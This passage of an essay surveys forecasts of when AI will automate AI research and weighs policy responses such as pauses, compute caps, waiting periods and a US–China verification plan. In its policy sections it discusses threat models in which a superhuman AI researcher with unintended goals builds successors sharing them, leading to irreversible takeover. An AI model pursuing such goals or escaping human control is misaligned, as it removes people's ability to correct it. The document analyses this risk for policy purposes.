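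Other forecasters have also substantially revised their forecasts. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz lists several people, including Patel, who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, nearly doubled his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a little under 30, though he called his guesses unstable. These people read the same reports and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

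Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He notes that some people wrote that they felt physically ill after METR's assessment. Anyone who reacts so strongly to evidence of acceleration should also react to evidence against it, such as OpenAI's survey or Google DeepMind's recovery.

Over a longer period, Tadepalli's charge doesn't fit the AI Futures Project well. Kokotajlo moved his median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar swing across the field, with timelines shortening in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and ending the year longer than they had been before those models. That looks more like overreaction in both directions than a constant bias towards early dates. Tadepalli may still be right about November. The group's next update will be a better test,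 because the group will have to weigh OpenAI's and Google's data on real work as well as METR's assessment.

### Why expert surveys give such different dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2047 date makes little sense beside the 2023 survey's date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job.

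The wording could produce this gap because a question about every task is abstract, while one about every occupation may make respondents think of surgeons, judges and other people who seem especially hard to replace. Full automation is reached only when the last of these jobs is automated. Automating every task also requires automating the hardest one, but respondents may not think of it that way.

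Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the question changes the answer. AI Impacts asked half the participants how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. It asked the other half for the probability of such machines after 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The published median is the year when the average curve crosses 50 percent.

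That curve rises slowly, so a small change in respondents' confidence can move the median by years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations and gets a 20 percent chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The probability therefore rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year on average (60 points in 55 years). A change in wording that made respondents 10 points less confident throughout that period would delay the median by about nine years. The shift from 2060 to 2047 may likewise reflect a fairly modest change in researchers' confidence. The range from 2048 to 2103 describes their views better than either median does.

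### Metaculus and the expert panel

On Metaculus, thousands of volunteers forecast when the first general AI system will be announced. Their median has moved back and forth, much as the AI Futures Project's has. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median of April 2030. By March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki. In the second half of 2026 it was November 2030, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. This last figure probably predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

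The definition is demanding in unusual ways. A Manifold market that copies the question requires, among other things, that the system pass a robotics test and a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. A system could therefore automate AI research without meeting these criteria.

A separate Metaculus question uses an easier definition, "weakly general" AI. Its median was June 2028 earlier in 2026 and is now September 2027. Forecasters on a third question expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding the two medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people answered the third question, but putting superintelligence before general AI shows that the site's forecasts don't come from a single consistent model.

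The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May survey, in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

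Those dates assume that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. The median date of 2050 means a 50 percent chance by then if the condition is met, so the overall chance by 2050 is 80 percent times 50 percent, or about 40 percent. Judging by the experts' 75 percent date of 2065, which assumes the same condition, their overall 50 percent date would be in the late 2050s.

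Answers to such questions can be misread, as happened with an earlier survey of the same panel. Its report first presented 23 percent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would say that the rapid scenario matched reality best. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's correction. The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose an expert sees a 10 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 95 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if progress is slower. The expected share is then 23 percent (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 15), more than twice the probability.

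The panel has updated much less than the AI Futures Project. The panel rates technological importance on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised AI's expected score for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. During roughly the same months, AI was surpassing most of the benchmark forecasts that Todd scored.

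### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

The panel's forecasts of time horizons were soon out of date. In spring 2026 the median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. Eight hours is only about 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's result. That would take five months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and ten months if it doubles every seven, as it used to, so the horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027 even at the slower rate.

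This is a good reason to trust these experts less on next year's time horizons, but it doesn't show that their AGI dates are wrong by the same amount. An expert who arrived at 2050 by extrapolating slow progress on tests should move that date a lot. An expert who expects AI to master tests quickly but still be unable to learn a job has less reason to move theirs. Patel held this second view in 2025.

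Several correct short-range forecasts can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose someone gives a fast model and a slow one even odds, and each high benchmark score is twice as likely if the fast model is right. One high score raises the fast model's probability to 67 percent, and three independent ones would raise it to 89 percent. But if all three scores are high because of the same new training methods, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 67 percent.

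Todd's results are closer to the second case. The questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon all depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Forecasters who expected it to continue have earned more trust in their predictions of test results over the next year. No scored question covered when automated research will start to speed itself up, or whether its gains will spread to other fields, so they have not yet shown that they can predict either.

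The competing views do disagree on some forecasts that can soon be checked. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic of *AI 2027* predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR that year. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down first, at least one of these forecasts is likely to look badly wrong by January 2028.

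## What each view implies for policy and for how soon to act

Governments and companies can't wait until January 2028 to see whose forecast was right, because many policies would come too late by then if the short-window view is correct. But some policies that people want now would cost a great deal and achieve little if that view is wrong. People's proposals depend mostly on how much time they think is left, and partly on how hard they think it is to make powerful AI safe.

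### Short window: slow AI development first

When Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, they called for the whole industry to pause or greatly slow work on the most capable models, and for governments to follow this with an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a SAR that reliably does what its developers intend. A SAR with other goals could build successors that share those goals.

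Christiano's narrower proposal is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If a company slowed down because its models had become dangerous, a rival that had stolen its models or methods could carry on, so weak security now makes it harder to slow down later. Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

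Christiano expects better security to take at least some months, and possibly 6 to 12. He also thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, so companies that waited for a clear emergency would probably finish securing their systems too late. Mowshowitz understands him to want a pause that lasts until companies also know how to control superintelligent systems, which could take much longer. Christiano admitted that few people share his view. But someone who expects AI to be easy to control could still accept the argument about security, because American companies don't want competitors to get their best algorithms.

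In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four ways for the United States to start by itself:

1. The government temporarily bans improvements to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. It could enforce the ban by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
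2. Companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. Companies use an AI model for AI research only after about nine months have passed since its training ended.
4. Independent assessors estimate the risk that each company will cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum.

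The first option needs almost no preparation, and the last needs the most. Lifland and colleagues would work through the options in that order but choose only one of the second and third.

The second option would require auditors to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is often difficult. Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgements by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing. A company that used this computing to improve its own models would pay the full cost but share the benefits with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent while working out the details.

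Members of the group have since estimated how much time several measures would gain. Most of the figures in the table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days |
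| 14-day waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research | 2 weeks to a SAR, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 months to a SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for making models more capable, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Waiting periods slow progress more than a single postponement does because they apply to every new generation of models. They also set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which limits how much progress can accelerate.

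The estimated delays are uncertain because they rely on the AI Futures Model, which had treated the recent acceleration as very unlikely. Even if the estimates are right, only the cap would cause a delay of as much as a year. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

### Plan A and the problem of China

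AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes the durable policy that the group has in mind. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only delay it until the world is ready.

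The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by someone who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and both governments would supervise where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The group expects the governments to find about 98.5 percent of the chips. They would then move these chips to data centres that both sides inspect.

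The two countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems under heavy guard, and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The plan doesn't allow unlimited time for this because the agreement would become less reliable with age. Arms control treaties often collapse within a few decades. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might eventually build a dangerous system with them, though the group calculates this would take more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also let developers train dangerous AI on smaller computers, which inspectors would struggle to find.

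The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop dangerous advances until development could continue without catastrophic risks. People would keep access to current, safe applications.

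Many critics of an American slowdown expect that it would let China overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues estimate that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for up to a year, and speed up again if China was about to take the lead. The American lead might grow if companies used that time to prevent theft.

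But a year may be too short to set up Plan A. Astral Codex Ten says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Unless governments started developing it well before a pause, the United States might have to resume before either side could properly check the other. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that, without preparation, countries might have to temporarily shut down most of their AI chips instead.

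Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose its benefits, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He still wants companies to slow down. He proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using much more capable models to improve later ones.

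Lifland supports much of this but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead is much shorter, he concludes that reducing the risk that far requires a deal with China. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

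Amodei also believes AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so he and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it would take to make such systems safe. A pause would directly hurt Amodei's company, which is a reason to examine his objections carefully, although the rules he proposes would also slow the company down.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a law banning recursive self-improvement would prohibit a programmer from using a coding agent to improve a training system. He doubts that such a ban would mean anything without a clear definition of the term. A cap on research computing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who or what does the research. A waiting period only partly avoids it, since auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn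 to do this through trial and error, which is a good reason to test the rules before anyone urgently needs them.

### Multi-year view: rules that tighten as AI improves

Someone who expects full automation around 2040 can oppose a pause today and still think the world will need one later. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, takes roughly this position, and argued in his discussion with Kokotajlo that it is too early to pause. Patel chose the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" to introduce the episode.

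Tom Davidson, who worked on several of the models of an intelligence explosion, has usually thought of the problem as one of having "limited chips to spend on pausing". If voters and governments will tolerate only one long pause, pausing now might leave no support for a pause when systems are more dangerous. But Davidson calls his thoughts very tentative and accepts that arguing about exact timing could make any pause less likely. He supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

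Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about overregulating AI. She considers the harm from overregulation tiny compared with the harm from underregulation. She also sees little risk that society would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for a very long time, since people wouldn't forget something so valuable.

Her argument doesn't answer Davidson's concern that a second pause might be impossible after the first. Lifland and colleagues respond to it more directly, saying they expect an early slowdown to set a precedent and teach governments how to manage a later one. Nobody has tried this with AI, so it's unclear whether a first pause would use up political support or build it. Even Lifland's group disagreed in August about whether to slow development aggressively right away. Some members thought doing so was clearly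 good and others thought it was neutral or only slightly good, but they all supported a moderate trial.

A government with more time can start with light rules and tighten them as AI improves. Safety testing is a cheap first step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates it would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of training a model such as GPT-6, or about 1 percent including staff time and delays. Governments also need their own experts who can test models before release. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no customer can use it yet.

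The limit on risk in the August proposals is a more ambitious version of this approach. A company would have to slow down only if assessors found that its work was too dangerous, and it could speed up by making the work safer. In the group's example, going at full speed would bring a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. With three leading companies and an 18-month period of danger, that would mean allowing each company a risk of roughly 1 percent a month:

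total risk = 1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 percent

This risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If regulation made the dangerous period longer, the monthly limit would have to fall. Over 30 months, a limit of 1 percent would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a limit just under 0.6 percent.

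In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the best system in principle was to judge whether each model is safe enough. But this requires skilled assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and a government could misuse their judgement to punish a company it disliked. The system therefore suits the multi-year view better than the short-window view. By December, when Lifland expected a SAR in 2027, he preferred caps on research computing to rules that depend on judging each model's safety.

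Rules that wait for evidence may come into force too late. Lifland and colleagues warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They therefore advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Their own triggers, such as AI finishing software projects that take several weeks, are instead meant to make planners reconsider their assumptions.

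That trigger may be close. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for the best models, and if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027. Models at that level would still succeed only half the time on test tasks of that length, so planners could reasonably ask for stronger evidence from real projects. But if they wait for that evidence before they start drafting a response, they will get little useful warning from the trigger.

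### Gradual view: resilience and better institutions

Kapoor and colleagues, who founded STABL to study how society adapts to AI, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want resilience, meaning defences that don't depend on every developer making its models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people. A resilient hospital, for example, could keep treating patients during a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launched it.

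Kapoor and colleagues criticise opponents of the AI industry who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe. They think these critics share a mistake with the industry's greatest enthusiasts, who also believe that AI capabilities almost entirely determine what happens to society. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slowdown can provide valuable time, but they object to using one just to protect existing arrangements, which they think bans on legal advice from AI do. They would rather reform the rules so that people can get the benefits safely.

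People who hold the short-window view can reply that institutional reform takes years. If a SAR arrives in 2027 and humans lose control of its successors, a better system of clinical trials won't help. The best response is that resilience is worth having under every forecast, since today's models can already do harm. STABL's planned measurements of recursive self-improvement could show early that the gradual view is wrong about the pace, but a warning helps only if someone can act on it quickly, and reforms that take years are too slow for that.

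Waiting periods could fill this gap with little downside for people who hold the gradual view. Lifland and colleagues calculate that limits on using new models for AI research slow a rapid takeoff much more than a gradual one. Such a rule would change little if Narayanan is right that automated research will mostly resemble a sophisticated search for better settings, but it would slow progress when that was most needed if he is wrong. Amodei similarly wants to allow routine use of AI in research but prevent a fully automated loop, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

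### RAND's advice to people who can't choose

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures without waiting for experts to agree. Defence planners already do this. They plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious.

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AI becomes transformative in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the results could include major accidents and dangerous systems without safeguards. If it takes until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built testing centres too soon, but both would still be useful.

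Sarma and colleagues think this argument leaves out some drawbacks. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may discourage open research or make defensive tools less useful. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never made. The argument also has no natural limit, since even a tiny chance of catastrophe can seem to justify any amount of spending.

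Sarma and colleagues separate policies that help on almost any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. Technical expertise in government, capable evaluators and forums for international cooperation belong in the first group. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if timelines are short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense mainly if they are long. For policies that depend on timelines, they want decision-makers to state their assumptions and revisit them as evidence arrives. They also recommend different signals for different kinds of policy.

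| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show that a dangerous ability exists, before release | A system can be dangerous before people use it widely |
| Research, computing and training of experts | All the time, whatever the forecasts | These investments take years, and repeatedly stopping and starting them is expensive |
| Jobs and income | When effects appear in wages, employment or productivity | Governments can observe these effects and match their response to them |

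The last row could easily lead to delay. Sarma and colleagues warn that better unemployment insurance and large retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments must build them before people start losing their jobs. Only the decision to use them can wait for the data. If AI replaced much of the workforce within months, retraining might not help, because there might be too few new jobs.

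For security, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also admit that many of their proposals would not be ready soon enough under the shortest timelines, in which human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029.

### When a policy takes 18 months

Suppose a policy takes 18 months to put in place. A government that starts now will have it ready in month 18, and one that waits a year will have it ready in month 30. Starting now therefore makes a difference only if the danger arrives between months 18 and 30.

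Suppose also that the policy would avert a loss of 100 if it were ready in time, and that starting a year early costs 5. Only the ratio of these two numbers matters.

gain from starting now = chance of danger in months 18 to 30 × 100 − 5

| View | Illustrative chance of danger in months 18 to 30 | Expected loss averted | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-window | 35 percent | 35 | +30 |
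| Multi-year | 15 percent | 15 | +10 |
| Gradual | 3 percent | 3 | −2 |

Starting now is worthwhile on the first two views. Any chance above 5 percent that the danger will come in that year is enough to justify it, even if it probably won't. The threshold is the cost of starting early divided by the loss averted. At a cost of 20, starting early would be worthwhile only on the short-window view, but at a cost of 1 it would be worthwhile even on the gradual view. Grace argues, in effect, that the cost is tiny compared with the loss. The hidden costs that Sarma and colleagues describe would raise the threshold, as would doubts about whether the policy would work.

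An even shorter timeline can make a slow policy less valuable. Suppose a fast policy takes three months and averts half as much loss, or 50, and that starting it a year early also costs 5. Starting it now rather than in a year helps if the danger arrives between months 3 and 15.

| When the danger is likely | Chance in months 3 to 15 | Chance in months 18 to 30 | Gain from starting the slow policy now | Gain from starting the fast policy now |
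|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later | 15 percent | 35 percent | +30 | +2.5 |
| Sooner | 50 percent | 4 percent | −1 | +20 |

In the second case, the danger will probably arrive before the slow policy is ready, whether the government starts now or in a year. Only the fast policy can help much. People who are most worried about AI may therefore care less about an 18-month programme than people with somewhat longer timelines.

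Fast policies can also make slow ones useful again. Suppose the fast policy is a pause that delays the danger by a year from month 3 onwards. In the second case, suppose the 50 percent chance of danger is spread evenly over months 3 to 15, with another 10 percent chance in months 15 to 18. Danger that would have arrived in months 6 to 18 now arrives in months 18 to 30, so the chance for that period rises from 4 percent to 47.5 percent. Starting the slow policy now is then worth 42.5 instead of −1. The AI Futures Project relies on this logic when it advises pausing first and negotiating afterwards. By the same logic, a pause would achieve much less if nobody used the time.

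Proposals differ greatly in how long they take to put in place. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could order a simple pause with little setup. Christiano expects security improvements to take up to a year, and the monitoring technology for Plan A needs one to two years. Anyone who thinks 2027 could be decisive should want work on monitoring to start before a pause, even though the technology might not be ready in time.

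### A plan for 2027 and for later

Mowshowitz argues that any plan should not assume the crucial events will come after 2027, but should still work if they do. He says he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so for that case he proposes getting more time.

Many proposals, taken alone, suit either an early danger or a later one, but not both. STABL's reforms would be valuable in the 2030s but could do little about a SAR next year. A one-year pause might prevent a disaster in 2027, but if the danger came in 2032, the pause could end without having prepared anyone for it. Plan A covers a longer period, but it needs a fast pause first if AI research is automated in 2027.

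Plan A also has drawbacks if AI develops slowly. Astral Codex Ten says that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, the plan won't matter much either way. That seems too generous, because the United States and China would have spent years inspecting each other's data centres and limiting their companies' research to control a danger that hadn't appeared.

Of the proposals here, waiting periods combined with better security and government testing come closest to working whether AI progress is fast or slow. Governments and companies could introduce them quickly, and they would still be useful if transformative AI took ten more years to arrive. They are too weak to deal with a rapid intelligence explosion by themselves, so governments would also need to be ready to order a pause at short notice.

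### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts can affect the pace of progress they predict, because people use them to make decisions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips were improving. The chip industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies knew they would fall behind competitors if they didn't match its pace. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

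A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 could attract money and researchers and help bring the date forward. It could also persuade governments to race, for fear that a rival would build it first. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

The same forecast could instead delay superintelligence by persuading people to slow down. The AI Futures Project hopes for this, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a SAR has a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10 percent chance if companies pause. If the chance of a pause is 10 percent, the overall chance of a SAR in 2027 is 64 percent. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a pause to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to 46 percent.

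Forecasters could use this effect as an excuse whenever a predicted danger fails to appear, by claiming that their warnings prevented it. They can avoid this by stating in advance what they expect with and without a slowdown, and what would count as a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason as well. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening doesn't help a government much in deciding what to do unless it also knows how much a particular policy would change that chance.
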